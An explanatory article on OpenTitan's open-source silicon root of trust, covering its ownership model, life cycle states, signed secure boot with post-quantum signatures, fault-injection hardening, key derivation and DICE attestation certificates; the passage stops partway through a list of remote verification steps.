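# OpenTitan's secure boot, attestation and cryptographic hardware

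## What OpenTitan is, who controls the chip and what it defends against

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a silicon root of trust, the small chip or circuit block that controls which firmware a device may run and holds the keys that prove the device's identity. Google launched the project in 2018 with lowRISC, a not-for-profit company in Cambridge, England, and several industrial and academic partners, and lowRISC still manages it. The semiconductor company Nuvoton makes the first commercial chip from the design, and Chromebooks have shipped with that chip since March 2026.

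A root of trust is the component whose correct behaviour the rest of a system's security assumes. Every computer has one, whether or not its designers planned it. A bootloader can check the operating system, which can check its applications, but some code has to run first, with nothing before it to check it. Software's own report that it is genuine doesn't help, since malicious software can report the same thing. The remedy in Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) is to start from a component that we have good reason to be certain about and build a chain of trust from there. OpenTitan puts that component in dedicated hardware, where nobody can change the first code after fabrication and software cannot read the root secrets.

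### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

OpenTitan's secure boot and attestation rely on hashes, digital signatures and certificates. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. Changing one bit of the data changes the hash, and nobody can practically construct different data with the same hash. A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved exactly that data. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation.

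Secure boot prevents unauthorised code from running. The ROM, the first code to run on an OpenTitan chip, contains public keys and uses them to check the signature on the first stage in flash memory. Each stage then checks the next. According to OpenTitan's security overview, a stage may not call back into an earlier one.

Measured boot hashes each boot stage and either records the hash (a "measurement") or mixes it into a key. This makes a change to the code detectable later, but doesn't block the code from running. Attestation lets a remote party check what the device is and what it booted. The device signs evidence of both, and the remote party checks the signature against a certificate that leads back to someone it trusts.

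Suppose a vendor signs version 5 of its firmware, finds a security flaw in it, and signs version 6. Both signatures are valid, so secure boot lets either version run unless the chip also keeps a minimum version number. The two versions have different measurements, so a server can use attestation to see which version a laptop started with and reject any still on version 5.

OpenTitan is meant to do all three. OpenTitan's *Security* adds the stricter goal that only a boot chain signed with the expected keys should be able to unlock the secrets stored on the chip.

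### The Silicon Creator and the Silicon Owner

Two parties, the Silicon Creator and the Silicon Owner, sign firmware for the chip. In OpenTitan's published logical security model, the Creator manufactures, packages and tests the chip and gives it its first identity. The Creator also controls the ROM and ROM_EXT (the "ROM extension"), an updatable second boot stage. The Owner controls the code that runs after ROM_EXT, starting with a bootloader called BL0. Several companies can share either role, and one company can hold both, in which case the chip needs only one identity.

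The Owner can change during the chip's life. For Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) the attraction is partly practical: an owner with its own signing keys sets its own update schedule and needs no co-signature from the manufacturer. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the design specification, has the change run roughly like this:

1. The current owner wipes its secrets and sends the chip a signed command to unlock ownership. The Creator cannot do this on the owner's behalf.
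2. The new owner generates keys, and either the previous owner or the Creator endorses the public halves with a signature.
3. ROM_EXT checks the endorsement, erases the flash pages available to the owner, replaces the owner's root secret with a fresh random value, and stores the new public keys.
4. The chip boots the new owner's code. Only when that works does the chip disable the previous owner's keys and lock ownership again.

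A new owner therefore has to trust the Creator but not the chip's previous owners. The transfer erases any code a hostile previous owner left behind. Afterwards, copied keys no longer authorise anything, and a copied owner secret no longer matches the one in the chip. The previous owner could never alter the ROM or sign a ROM_EXT. The new owner can partly check the Creator's work, because the Creator's code is open to the Owner's inspection and a measurement of it goes into the Creator identity. The transfer also protects the previous owner, whose identity the new owner cannot access.

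This argument has some gaps. The specification also allows a variant in which software already on the chip fetches and installs the new owner's image. This variant skips the flash erasure in step 3, though the old code partitions can be erased afterwards. An endorser may attach restrictions that later transfers cannot lift, such as tying the keys to one device. A previous owner who had physically extracted the Creator-level secrets could also get around these protections, so they depend on how well the chip resists physical attack in a laboratory.

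The draft document that OpenTitan keeps with the ROM_EXT firmware uses different names and distinguishes more states. An owner can unlock a chip for any successor, or only for one whose public key the owner specifies in advance. The second option seems safer for a chip shipped by post, because the first lets anyone who intercepts the parcel claim the chip.

### Life cycle states

Ownership determines whose code runs, while a separate setting, the life cycle state, controls whether anyone can attach a debugger and affects which keys the chip can produce. The state is stored in one-time programmable (OTP) memory, where each bit can change only once, so a chip cannot return to an earlier state. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* defines the states as follows.

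| State | What works | How a chip gets there |
|---|---|---|
| RAW | Nothing except the move to testing | Fresh from the factory |
| TEST_UNLOCKED | Processor, debugging, factory test functions, direct access to stored memory | Secret token |
| TEST_LOCKED | As RAW; protects chips in transit between test sites | From TEST_UNLOCKED |
| DEV | Processor and debugging | Token, from testing |
| PROD | Processor only | Token, from testing |
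| PROD_END | As PROD, with no route to RMA | Token, from testing |
| RMA (return for repair) | Everything, as in testing | From PROD or DEV with a token unique to the device; from testing without one |
| SCRAP | Nothing, though the state stays readable | From any other valid state, without the owner's consent |

The Creator holds the token that moves a production chip into the RMA life cycle state, which reopens it for full debugging. Two mechanisms protect the owner's secrets when this happens. The hardware erases the owner's flash content before the change takes effect, and the key manager mixes the life cycle state into the keys it derives, so a chip in RMA produces different keys from the same chip in production. The Creator therefore can't use the reopened chip to impersonate its former owner or decrypt what the owner's keys protected. An owner who doesn't want the Creator to be able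 to reopen the chip can ask for PROD_END parts, but gives up the chance of a repair diagnosis.

### What the chip has to withstand

OpenTitan's *Lightweight Threat Model* starts with attackers who have physical access to the chip, either in the field or during manufacture. It also covers remote attackers and malicious owners, such as someone who buys one device and studies it to learn how to attack others of the same type. The things to protect include keys, the integrity of running code, the counters that stop someone reinstalling old firmware, and the quality of the chip's random numbers.

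Two kinds of physical attack matter most. In a side-channel attack, the attacker lets the chip work normally, measures its timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions, and uses the measurements to work out the secret. In fault injection, the attacker disturbs the chip with a laser, a voltage glitch or an electromagnetic pulse to cause an error they can exploit, such as skipping the instruction that rejects a bad signature.

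Earl Grey, the discrete chip that Nuvoton makes, is a complete microcontroller built with these attacks in mind. According to the datasheet from OpenTitan, its main parts are:

- **Ibex**, a 32-bit processor for the open RISC-V instruction set. A second copy runs in lockstep with the first, so that a fault in one shows up as a disagreement.
- Memories: 32 KiB of ROM, 1 MiB of flash in two banks, 128 KiB of main working memory and 2 KiB of OTP. The chip scrambles what it stores in them.
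- The key manager, which derives keys step by step from a root secret and keeps them away from software.
- Cryptographic blocks for AES encryption and for two families of hash function, a random number generator, and OTBN, a small programmable processor for the large-number arithmetic of public-key cryptography.
- The life cycle controller, which enforces the states above.
- The alert handler, which collects alarm signals from the other blocks. It can interrupt the processor or respond entirely in hardware, which matters if the processor is the part under attack.

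### The chip family and its record

Earl Grey is one of several OpenTitan designs. Darjeeling is a block for use inside a larger chip, such as a server processor. According to its datasheet, its processing and cryptography are much the same as Earl Grey's, but it has fewer external interfaces and adds mailboxes and data-transfer hardware for communicating with the host chip. Peppermint is the newest and smallest design. lowRISC announced it in August in *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026). It is intended for wearables and microcontrollers, where it would sleep most of the time and wake for security tasks. Peppermint is still a plan. Design work runs through the second half of 2026, and lowRISC expects to complete software and verification in the first half of 2027.

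Earl Grey 2, the successor to the shipped chip, uses different memory technology and different post-quantum cryptography (algorithms meant to resist attacks by quantum computers). It is developed on the project's main branch, so the current documentation may describe a chip that does not exist yet. OpenTitan directs readers who want the shipped design to a branch named earlgrey_1.0.0.

The partners announced OpenTitan in November 2019. Nuvoton began fabricating production silicon in February 2025. According to OpenTitan's timeline, the chip company Rivos reported a working root of trust based on Darjeeling in October 2025. Chromebooks with Earl Grey followed in March 2026.

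As of early December 2026, the public record confirms only that Google plans to use the chip in its data centres, though it may already have deployed it without an announcement. In March 2026 Google wrote that it was working on the deployment and expected it later that year. lowRISC went further than Google early in 2026, listing OpenTitan on its front page as already in production for Google's data centres, but its *Newsroom* carried no announcement of the deployment by 25 November. lowRISC also writes on its project page, *OpenTitan*, that Nuvoton's chips are in "several Google products and services", and Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists OpenTitan among the open-source projects behind its Titan chips, the established root of trust in its servers. Neither statement confirms that Earl Grey runs in the data centres.

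### What is open, and how much that helps

The project publishes the RTL (register-transfer level code, from which a chip's digital circuits are generated), tests, reference firmware and documentation under a permissive licence. A manufacturer still needs parts that nobody publishes, which lowRISC lists as the analogue components, including the physical entropy source, the foundry's own memory and power circuits, and vendor-specific software. Every random key depends on noise from the entropy source. OpenTitan's public code checks that noise, but the circuit that produces it is proprietary.

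From 2009 Google bought ready-made roots of trust with little or no access to their source, and by 2014 it had concluded that it could not properly assess them. Building its own chip would have addressed that problem even if Google had kept the design secret. Publishing the design lets everyone else who relies on the chip inspect it too, and lets companies split the cost of testing it. Google reports more than 40,000 tests running nightly and test coverage above 90 per cent. Those figures concern whether the logic works as designed, not whether the chip withstands a laser attack. Outsiders have to attack the chip to test that, and Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* announces that the institute has signed up to do so.

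Attackers can read the design too, and OpenTitan's threat model includes documentation and design data in the attack surface. Someone planning a fault attack can learn where the signature check happens and what guards it from an afternoon's reading, whereas on a closed chip they would first have to work this out. But secrecy only delays attackers, because a well-equipped laboratory can reverse-engineer a closed chip once and reuse the result on every copy. OpenPRoT's *Threat Model*, from a related firmware project, sensibly assumes that the attacker knows everything public and that only the signing keys are critical. Openness looks like a good trade only if people actually examine and attack the design.

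The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that published source does not prove that the chip on the circuit board matches it. The design goes through synthesis, physical layout, integration with proprietary parts and fabrication before it becomes a chip, and OpenTitan's threat model includes attackers at the manufacturing stage. An owner can check firmware by comparing a hash of the Creator's code with the code it inspected, but no comparable hash exists for transistors. The Creator's certificate is useful because it shows that a known party vouches for the hardware, but a buyer can't confirm that assurance from the source. A company that commissioned its own chips and became its own Creator, as Google suggests, would still depend on a foundry.

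Physical testing of finished chips narrows the gap somewhat. lowRISC concedes in *OpenTitan's physical security testing framework* that transparent designs are not enough and that only rigorous physical testing proves resilience. An outsider can simulate the published design, or load it onto a reprogrammable chip, without asking anyone. Testing the real silicon is harder because Nuvoton's parts are not sold on the open market, so a researcher without a supplier may have to remove one from a Chromebook.

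## How the chip checks its firmware from reset to the owner's code

Anyone can follow Earl Grey's boot in the published source. The ROM checks ROM_EXT, ROM_EXT checks BL0, and from there the owner's code controls the boot. Each check has to withstand both an attacker who supplies a bad image and one who disturbs the chip while it checks the image.

### From reset to the Creator's keys

At reset, the processor can run code only from the ROM. The hardware enforces this through enhanced Physical Memory Protection (ePMP), a unit in the Ibex processor that sets read, write and execute permissions for each region of memory. The ROM can read flash to check it, but nothing in flash can run yet. According to OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Specification*, the ROM then clears the processor's registers, turns on the scrambling of working memory and starts a watchdog timer, which resets the chip if the boot hangs.

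Flash has two slots for ROM_EXT. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* page, the ROM first tries the image with the higher security version, then the other if the first fails verification. The page describes the development branch, where the major and minor version numbers break ties.

Each image begins with a 1,024-byte header called a manifest. OpenTitan's *Manifest Format* lists its fields, which include the signature, the signer's public key, the limits of the executable code, the address where execution starts and several version numbers. An identifier field reads "OTRE" for a ROM_EXT image and "OTB0" for the owner's first stage, so one cannot be used in place of the other.

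The ROM uses the public key in the manifest only to look up a key among those the Creator wrote into OTP at manufacture. The manifest's key alone doesn't prove that an image is legitimate, because an attacker could sign a malicious image with their own key and include the matching public key, and the signature would be valid. If no stored key matches, or the matching key is not valid in the chip's life cycle state, the ROM rejects the image. OpenTitan's documentation is inconsistent about some combinations of key type and life cycle state, such as whether a development key also works in RMA, but it is consistent that a chip in PROD or PROD_END accepts only production keys.

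Keeping the keys in OTP lets the Creator give different products different keys without changing the ROM. It also uses up scarce space. In OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*, each key for ECDSA-P256, the conventional signature scheme, takes 68 bytes: 64 for the key and 4 for its type. Each key for SLH-DSA, the post-quantum scheme, takes 40. The chip has room for four of each, plus a 32-byte hash of the whole block:

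4 × 68 + 4 × 40 + 32 = 272 + 160 + 32 = 464 bytes

That is more than a fifth of the chip's 2 KiB of OTP. The hardware does not continuously check this part of OTP for corruption, so the ROM copies the keys into working memory, recomputes their hash and compares it with the stored hash before using any key.

### Tying a signature to particular chips

Next the ROM computes the digest, the hash that the signature has to match. The formula in OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* is:

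digest = SHA256(usage constraints read from hardware || rest of the image)

The symbol || means joining two strings of bytes end to end. The usage constraints are manifest fields for the chip's 256-bit device ID, two manufacturing states (one for the Creator, one for the Owner) and the life cycle state. Eleven selector bits determine which of these constraints apply. Bits 0 to 7 each select one 32-bit word of the device ID, bits 8 and 9 select the manufacturing states, and bit 10 selects the life cycle state. For each selected field, the ROM uses the chip's actual value instead of the one in the manifest. For unselected fields, it uses a fixed placeholder.

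The Creator can restrict a diagnostic ROM_EXT to one returned chip by setting selector bits 0 to 7, writing that chip's ID into the manifest and signing the image in the normal way. The ROM computes the digest using the ID it reads from hardware, so on any other chip the digest differs and the signature check fails. An attacker can't avoid this check by clearing the selector bits, because the signature covers them too. Selecting only some words of the ID would let the image run on every chip that shares those words. Bit 10 could be used to restrict an image to chips in the RMA life cycle state.

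OpenTitan does it this way so that signing tools need no changes, since the manifest already contains the expected values when the signer hashes it. Another benefit, which seems at least as useful, is that the code has no separate test for the right chip that an attacker could skip with a glitch.

### Two signatures, one of them optional

Shipped Earl Grey chips can require two signatures on ROM_EXT, one using ECDSA-P256 and the other using SLH-DSA, formerly called SPHINCS+. ECDSA relies on elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could forge its signatures. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions and is meant to resist such a computer. Jade Philipoom of zeroRISC, a company that contributes to OpenTitan, explains why OpenTitan adopted SLH-DSA early in *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan* (2024). A chip may stay in use for 20 years, and nobody can add a new algorithm to its ROM.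 If the ROM supported only ECDSA, an attacker with a quantum computer could run their own code in early boot and undermine everything after it, including ownership transfer.

Philipoom favored SLH-DSA over post-quantum schemes based on lattices, a newer foundation for cryptography, partly out of caution. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions, which researchers have studied for a long time. Newer constructions can fail suddenly, as SIKE did when cryptographers broke it after it had reached the late stages of the US standards competition. Earl Grey was also better at hashing than at lattice arithmetic. However, an SLH-DSA signature and public key take up more space, about 8 kB together compared with about 5 kB for the lattice scheme ML-DSA-65.

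When SLH-DSA is on, both the ECDSA and SLH-DSA signatures have to pass. *Landing SPHINCS+ on OpenTitan*, the second of Philipoom's posts, explains that the SLH-DSA code was new and the project didn't want a bug in it to weaken a check that already worked. The ECDSA check adds fairly little to the boot time. The third post, *Future of PQC on OpenTitan*, gives the times for a chip running at 100 MHz.

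| Scheme | Where it applies | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-3072 | Older design documents | 2.4 ms |
| ECDSA-P256 | Shipped chips and the development branch | 4.2 ms |
| SLH-DSA | Shipped chips | 9.3 ms |
| ML-DSA-87 | Development branch, December 2026 | – |

The two checks on a shipped chip thus take about 13.5 ms. The first Earl Grey samples, in 2024, needed just under 13 ms for SLH-DSA alone. They used the hash function SHAKE, whose hardware includes side-channel protection that slows it down. Checking a signature involves no secrets and doesn't need that protection, so the project switched to the faster, unprotected SHA-2 hardware for the next version.

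The post-quantum check is optional on the shipped design, and the Creator turns it on or off at manufacture by writing a setting into OTP. According to a comment in OpenTitan's *spx_verify.h*, one specific 32-bit value turns SLH-DSA off and any other value turns it on, so the check runs if the setting is corrupted. The check is always off in the TEST_UNLOCKED states, when the factory may not have written the setting yet. Google advertises the production chip as supporting post-quantum secure boot, but support doesn't mean that a given Chromebook has it switched on.

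By December 2026 the development branch had replaced SLH-DSA with ML-DSA-87, a lattice scheme. The ROM on that branch requires an ML-DSA-87 signature as well as the ECDSA one, unless an OTP setting disables that requirement, and OTBN speeds up the check. The hardware argument against lattice schemes had weakened in the meantime. The project approved OTBN extensions for them in December 2025, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan big number OTBN accelerator hardware extensions for post quantum cryptography*.

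Older pages can mislead readers about which signature scheme the chip uses. The *Mask ROM Specification* still lists RSA-3072 keys, and an earlier version of OpenTitan's *Manifest Format* has an 896-byte header with a field called "modulus", an RSA term. The current header still reserves 384 bytes for a signature, the size of an RSA-3072 signature, but the ECDSA signature takes up only the first 64 bytes and the rest is padding.

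### ROM_EXT and the owner's code

Once the signatures pass, the ROM unlocks execution from flash, marks the ROM_EXT region as executable and jumps to it. ROM_EXT then verifies BL0 much as the ROM verified ROM_EXT. It reads a manifest in the same format, takes the selected constraints from the hardware, computes the digest and checks the signature with the current owner's keys. The owner chooses how many signing keys to register and, in the development branch, whether to use ECDSA, ML-DSA-87 or both.

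Before handing over control, ROM_EXT has other tasks, mainly advancing the key manager and carrying out requests such as a change of owner. It then makes the Creator's memory regions unwritable, marks BL0 as executable and jumps to it. The Creator's guarantee ends at that jump, but an owner can extend the chain by having BL0 check a kernel and the kernel check applications. The Creator's code doesn't require this.

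Each manifest contains a security version so that the chip can reject old images that still have valid signatures. The chip keeps two minimum versions in a reserved part of flash, one for ROM_EXT and one for BL0. OpenTitan's *boot_data Struct Reference* shows both in a record that also includes a hash of its contents. The ROM rejects any ROM_EXT whose version is below its minimum, as OpenTitan's *Software APIs* specifies. ROM_EXT does the same for BL0, then repeats the comparison in a form that is harder to glitch.

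Preferring the newer ROM_EXT slot does not by itself prevent rollback, because an attacker who could damage the newer image would make the ROM fall back to the older one. Only the stored minimum version prevents this. For BL0, the owner raises the minimum with a separate request to ROM_EXT, so installing a new image need not immediately block the old one. An owner can try version 6, return to version 5 if there are problems, and raise the minimum once version 6 has proved reliable.

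### When a signing key leaks

Rollback protection doesn't help if someone steals the Creator's signing key, because the thief can sign an image with any version number. Each key slot in OTP therefore has a state, which can only move from blank to provisioned to revoked, in that order, and the ROM accepts only provisioned keys. On Earl Grey, the first slot holds a key for testing and RMA, and the other three hold keys for normal use. If one of those three leaks, the factory can mark it revoked on every new chip and sign with another, without changing the ROM.

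Chips made before the leak was discovered still have the stolen key marked as valid, so their ROM will run any code the thief signs with it. OpenTitan acknowledges in *Secure Boot* that the scheme does not protect these chips. The Earl Grey design leaves the key states writable after manufacture, so an update could in principle revoke a key on a chip already in use. But the update must be installed before an attacker with the stolen key gets hold of the chip, because the attacker could install their own ROM_EXT, which controls later writes to OTP. Revocation in the field might therefore protect a laptop that gets its updates promptly, but it would do little for one that an attacker intercepts in the post.

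### Resisting a well-timed glitch

Everything so far assumes that the processor executes its instructions correctly, and fault injection breaks that assumption. A normal program stores the result of a signature check as 0 or 1, so one flipped bit reverses it. OpenTitan's boot code stores "true" as 0x739 and "false" as 0x1d4:

- 0x739 = 111 0011 1001
- 0x1d4 = 001 1101 0100

The two values differ in 8 of their 11 bits, so a fault would have to flip exactly those eight to turn one into the other. OpenTitan's *Software APIs* explains that the values are short enough for the processor to load each with a single instruction. Inverting every bit of one value does not produce the other.

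The code also repeats its comparisons. A hardened check tests that two values are equal, then tests that they are not unequal. Either failure leads to an illegal instruction that stops normal execution, so skipping one branch is not enough to get past the check. Compilers delete tests that look redundant, such as a second test that x is 0 inside a block that runs only if x is 0. To preserve the second test, the functions in OpenTitan's *hardened.h* "launder" a value by passing it through a step that the compiler cannot analyze. According to the file's comments, laundering works only with the LLVM compiler and guarantees nothing, so someone still has to inspect the machine code.

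The signature check produces a number instead of a yes-or-no answer. To let the processor run code from flash, the ROM has to write a specific 32-bit number, U, to the flash controller. It computes U = A ⊕ B, where ⊕ (exclusive or) compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The ECDSA check produces A only if its signature is valid, and the SLH-DSA check produces B only if its signature is valid. On a chip with SLH-DSA turned off, the OTP setting that turns it off equals B, so a valid ECDSA signature is enough to produce U. If a check fails, the result is a different number, which does not let the processor run code from flash.

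The code in OpenTitan's *spx_verify.c* produces B when an SLH-DSA signature is valid. Verification ends with a computed value of four 32-bit words, r₁ to r₄, which should equal four words from the public key, e₁ to e₄. The code has four constants, s₁ to s₄, chosen so that s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ s₃ ⊕ s₄ = B. It computes rᵢ ⊕ eᵢ ⊕ sᵢ for each word and XORs the four results together. If every rᵢ equals its eᵢ, those terms cancel and B remains. If any word is wrong, a second variable forces the result to all ones, so that errors in two words can't cancel each other. One loop runs forwards and the next backwards, and the code checks both counters afterwards in case a glitch cut a loop short.

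A glitch could also stop the ROM from configuring the hardware, for instance by blocking the write that turns on an alarm. The ROM therefore keeps a record of what its important registers should contain and checks the registers against this record just before it jumps to ROM_EXT.

If the boot fails, the ROM enters a shutdown routine. It reports an error code, redacted according to a setting in OTP to limit what an attacker can learn, and signals the alert handler to shut the chip down. In case that fails, the ROM also disables the key manager, blocks access to flash, prevents any code from running except a small endless loop, scrambles working memory and waits for the watchdog to reset the chip.

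### Eight new flaws, and which ones an update can fix

These defences look like clumsy code to a reader who doesn't know their purpose. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) set out to solve this problem, among others, with *MJOLNIR*, a pipeline of AI agents that searches root-of-trust projects for security bugs. One agent first summarises the project's design and its deliberate oddities. Others examine the source one file at a time, a sceptical reviewer tries to dismiss their findings, and another agent writes a test to reproduce each finding that survives.

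In November 2026 the team reported scanning two parts of OpenTitan once each with the model Gemini 3.8 Flash. The ROM_EXT scan covered about 1,300 lines of code, cost $47 and ended with three findings. The other scan covered about 23,500 lines of Earl Grey's top-level RTL, which connects the chip's blocks and includes the flash controller and alert handler. It cost $146 and ended with five findings. OpenTitan's maintainers confirmed all eight as previously unknown, security-relevant bugs.

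A bug counts as security-relevant if attacker-controlled input can violate one of the project's security objectives, which the team extended to include keeping the chip's services available, or if the code lacks a countermeasure that the threat model requires, such as a repeated comparison. A bug can qualify without a working attack on a real chip. Experts can disagree about what qualifies. Two of the reviewers who labelled findings for Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips, agreed only 51 per cent of the time, largely because one gave more weight to whether a flaw was exploitable by itself.

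MacDonald and colleagues reproduced seven of the eight OpenTitan findings, but only in software tests or simulations of single hardware modules, not on a chip. They are withholding the details until the projects have fixes. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell how serious the eight findings are or which of them exist in chips already sold.

More scans of OpenTitan would probably add to the eight findings. On Caliptra firmware with 34 known bugs, the same model found 10, and a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, found 17. Across five scans of Caliptra's runtime firmware, 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared in only one scan.

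The Creator can correct the three ROM_EXT bugs with a signed update. Correcting the five RTL bugs only fixes chips made afterward, because the RTL defines the chip's circuits. Chips already made keep the flaws, though their firmware may be able to avoid triggering them. The ROM's contents are also fixed at fabrication, so Earl Grey's designers keep the ROM small and leave whatever they can to ROM_EXT.

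Designs that sit inside a larger chip may not be able to use that approach, because the most advanced manufacturing processes may not offer built-in flash for an updatable stage. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* proposes splitting the ROM in two. The base ROM is the same in every integrated version and can't be patched. A second ROM contains the start-up code specific to the larger chip, and the Creator can patch at least 32 places in it, each between 4 and 32 bytes long.

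A patch is a signed block of replacement code in OTP. At each boot the base ROM finds the latest patch, verifies its signature, copies the code into working memory and loads the addresses to be replaced into special registers. It hashes the copy to make sure nothing changed during copying, then locks the registers. Whenever the processor fetches an instruction from one of those addresses, the hardware supplies the replacement. A correction too long for the few bytes available can use them to jump to more code elsewhere in memory.

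The designers expect manufacturers to apply most patches in the factory, and they regard patching in the field as a rare last resort. The patches have only conventional signatures because time and OTP space are limited, so a quantum computer that could forge those signatures could also forge a patch. The proposal describes the base ROM as "guaranteed" to be free of bugs, but this is better read as a goal. Fixing a mistake in the base ROM, or in the circuits that redirect the instructions, would still require new silicon.

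## How the chip derives its keys and proves what it is running

The boot code checks signatures, and the key manager derives secret keys that depend on the chip, its settings and the code it boots. The chip uses these keys to encrypt its own data and to sign evidence about itself. Code that replaces the genuine firmware gets different signing keys, so it cannot produce the genuine firmware's evidence.

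### A chain that runs one way

The chain starts from RootKey, a random secret that the Creator writes into OTP at manufacture. The key manager derives three more keys from it in turn using KMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key as well as data. The same key and data always give the same 256-bit result, but nobody can work backwards from the result to the key. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, in its edition for the shipped chip, gives these formulas (here with the shorter names that later documents use for some inputs):

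CreatorRootKey = KMAC(RootKey, CreatorSeed | HealthState | DeviceIdentifier | SoftwareBinding | HardwareRevisionSecret)

OwnerIntermediateKey = KMAC(CreatorRootKey, OwnerSeed | SoftwareBinding)

OwnerKey = KMAC(OwnerIntermediateKey, SoftwareBinding)

The symbol | joins the inputs. Each has a fixed width, so two different sets of inputs cannot run together into the same string.

| Input | What it is | Where it comes from |
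|---|---|---|
| RootKey | The device's root secret | OTP, hidden from software after manufacture |
| CreatorSeed | A second secret from the Creator | Flash, hidden from software |
| HealthState | Life cycle state, debug mode and a hash of the ROM | Measured at boot |
| DeviceIdentifier | A unique 256-bit serial number, not secret | OTP |
| HardwareRevisionSecret | A constant that all chips of one design share | Logic gates, hidden from software |
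| OwnerSeed | A random secret, replaced when the owner changes | Flash, hidden from the owner's software |
| SoftwareBinding | A value that represents code or its signer, different at each step | A register that boot code fills in and can lock |

The development branch arranges the secrets differently. In its version of OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, CreatorSeed enters at the second step and OwnerSeed at the third, so a change of owner changes the OwnerKey but not the OwnerIntermediateKey. On the shipped chip, it changes both. The hardware description in OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* matches the shipped chip's formulas.

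Software never handles RootKey because the key manager reads it from OTP directly in hardware. Before loading RootKey, the key manager fills the register that will hold it with random values, which makes the electrical change during loading unpredictable. Software can advance the key manager to the next key but cannot read the current one. Each new key overwrites the last, and only a reset returns the key manager to the start.

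Before the owner's code runs, ROM_EXT advances the key manager to OwnerKey. It also blocks access to the flash pages that contain the two seeds, as OpenTitan's *SiVal ROM_EXT* describes. An attacker who takes over BL0 therefore can't derive the Creator's keys. If the key manager detects a fault, it overwrites all its keys with random data and stops working until the next reset.

OpenTitan has another key manager design, which stores several keys in slots. According to its *Theory of Operation*, this design can derive keys with KMAC or with HKDF running on OTBN.

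### Keys for the owner's software

The owner's software needs keys for its own purposes, such as encrypting a password database. It gets them through one more derivation:

VersionedKey = KMAC(OwnerKey, KeyVersion | KeyID | Salt | SoftwareExportConstant)

Software chooses the version, the ID and the salt. The constant is part of the chip's logic and makes it harder to attack OwnerKey with carefully chosen inputs.

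The version number protects data against old, vulnerable firmware. When ROM_EXT verifies BL0, it copies a maximum key version from BL0's manifest into a lockable register, and the key manager will not derive keys above that maximum. Suppose firmware version 5 has a security flaw. Version 6 raises the maximum from 5 to 6, reads the old data with a version 5 key and encrypts it again with a version 6 key. An attacker who then gets the chip to boot the old firmware can derive keys only up to version 5, so they can't read the data.

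Software can read a versioned key or have the key manager sideload it. Sideloading sends the key through dedicated registers straight to the AES, KMAC or OTBN block, so software can use the key without reading it, and a bug that leaks memory doesn't leak the key. Sideloading helps less against an attacker who controls the running software, because they can still use the AES block to decrypt data until the chip resets.

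### Attestation and sealing need different keys

Sealing means encrypting data so that only the same device, in an accepted state, can decrypt it. Sealing keys have to stay the same across firmware updates so that the device can still decrypt its data, while attestation keys have to change with every update so that a server can tell the versions apart. The key manager therefore runs two key chains in parallel. Each advance command triggers two KMAC calculations, one per chain, which use different previous keys and software bindings.

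OpenTitan specifies most of these bindings, and the firmware source in OpenTitan's *dice_chain.c* fills in the details.

| Key | Binding for attestation | Binding for sealing |
|---|---|---|
| CreatorRootKey | Hash of the OTP contents | A tag from the ROM_EXT manifest |
| OwnerIntermediateKey | Measurement of ROM_EXT | The identifier "OTRE", which is the same in every ROM_EXT |
| OwnerKey | Combined hash of BL0 and the owner's configuration | The category of key that verified BL0 (production, development or test) and a value the owner chooses |

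The sealing chain depends on who signed the code and very little on what the code does. Any BL0 that the owner signs with the same key can unseal the data, even one with a serious bug. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, which OpenTitan follows, warns that sealing works well only alongside a verified boot. If an attacker could run unsigned code, that code could supply the expected sealing values.

### From keys to certificates

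DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) is a standard way to turn such a chain into certificates. At each step, the key manager derives a seed from its current attestation key, and OTBN turns the seed into an ECDSA-P256 key pair. The private key signs the certificate for the next stage. Earl Grey's firmware produces three certificates, whose contents appear in OpenTitan's *dice.c*:

- UDS (Unique Device Secret) comes from CreatorRootKey. It contains hashes of the Creator's and owner's settings in OTP, hashes of the Creator's code-signing keys and their states, and a flag that shows whether hardware debugging is open. The Creator has it signed at manufacture.
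- CDI_0 (CDI stands for Compound Device Identifier) comes from OwnerIntermediateKey. It contains the hash and security version of ROM_EXT. The UDS key signs it.
- CDI_1 comes from OwnerKey. It contains the hash and security version of BL0, a hash of the owner's configuration, and a flag that shows whether a non-production key verified BL0. The CDI_0 key signs it.

OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes an older scheme with only two certificates, a Creator certificate and an owner certificate called CDI0. In that scheme, the chip derives the Creator's key only when software requests an attestation update, not on a regular boot. The firmware source has no such condition. The firmware derives the UDS key, then CDI_0 for ROM_EXT, then CDI_1 for the owner, and OpenTitan's newer secure boot overview confirms that this happens on every boot, so the newer account is correct for Earl Grey. A Chromebook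 could differ only if its Creator had signed a ROM_EXT built from other code.

ROM_EXT derives the keys on every boot but keeps their certificates in flash. It compares each certificate's serial number, which identifies a public key, with the key it has just derived. If the CDI_0 or CDI_1 certificate no longer matches, ROM_EXT builds a replacement. It can't replace the UDS certificate, because the key that signed it is not on the chip. If the UDS certificate doesn't match, the chip boots normally but later attestation fails.

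The UDS key is the most sensitive of the three because a flawed ROM_EXT with access to it could certify a false measurement of itself. Only a section of ROM_EXT that is meant to stay the same across updates uses this key, and that section derives the UDS and CDI_0 keys before the updatable part runs.

### What a remote verifier checks

Suppose a company's server wants to know what a laptop's chip has booted before letting the laptop onto the network.

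1. The server sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before.
2. The owner's firmware signs the challenge with its own attestation key. It returns the signature, a certificate for that key signed by the CDI_1 key, and the three certificates above.
3. The server establishes that the UDS certificate belongs to a genuine chip, and checks its debug flag and the hashes of the chip's settings.
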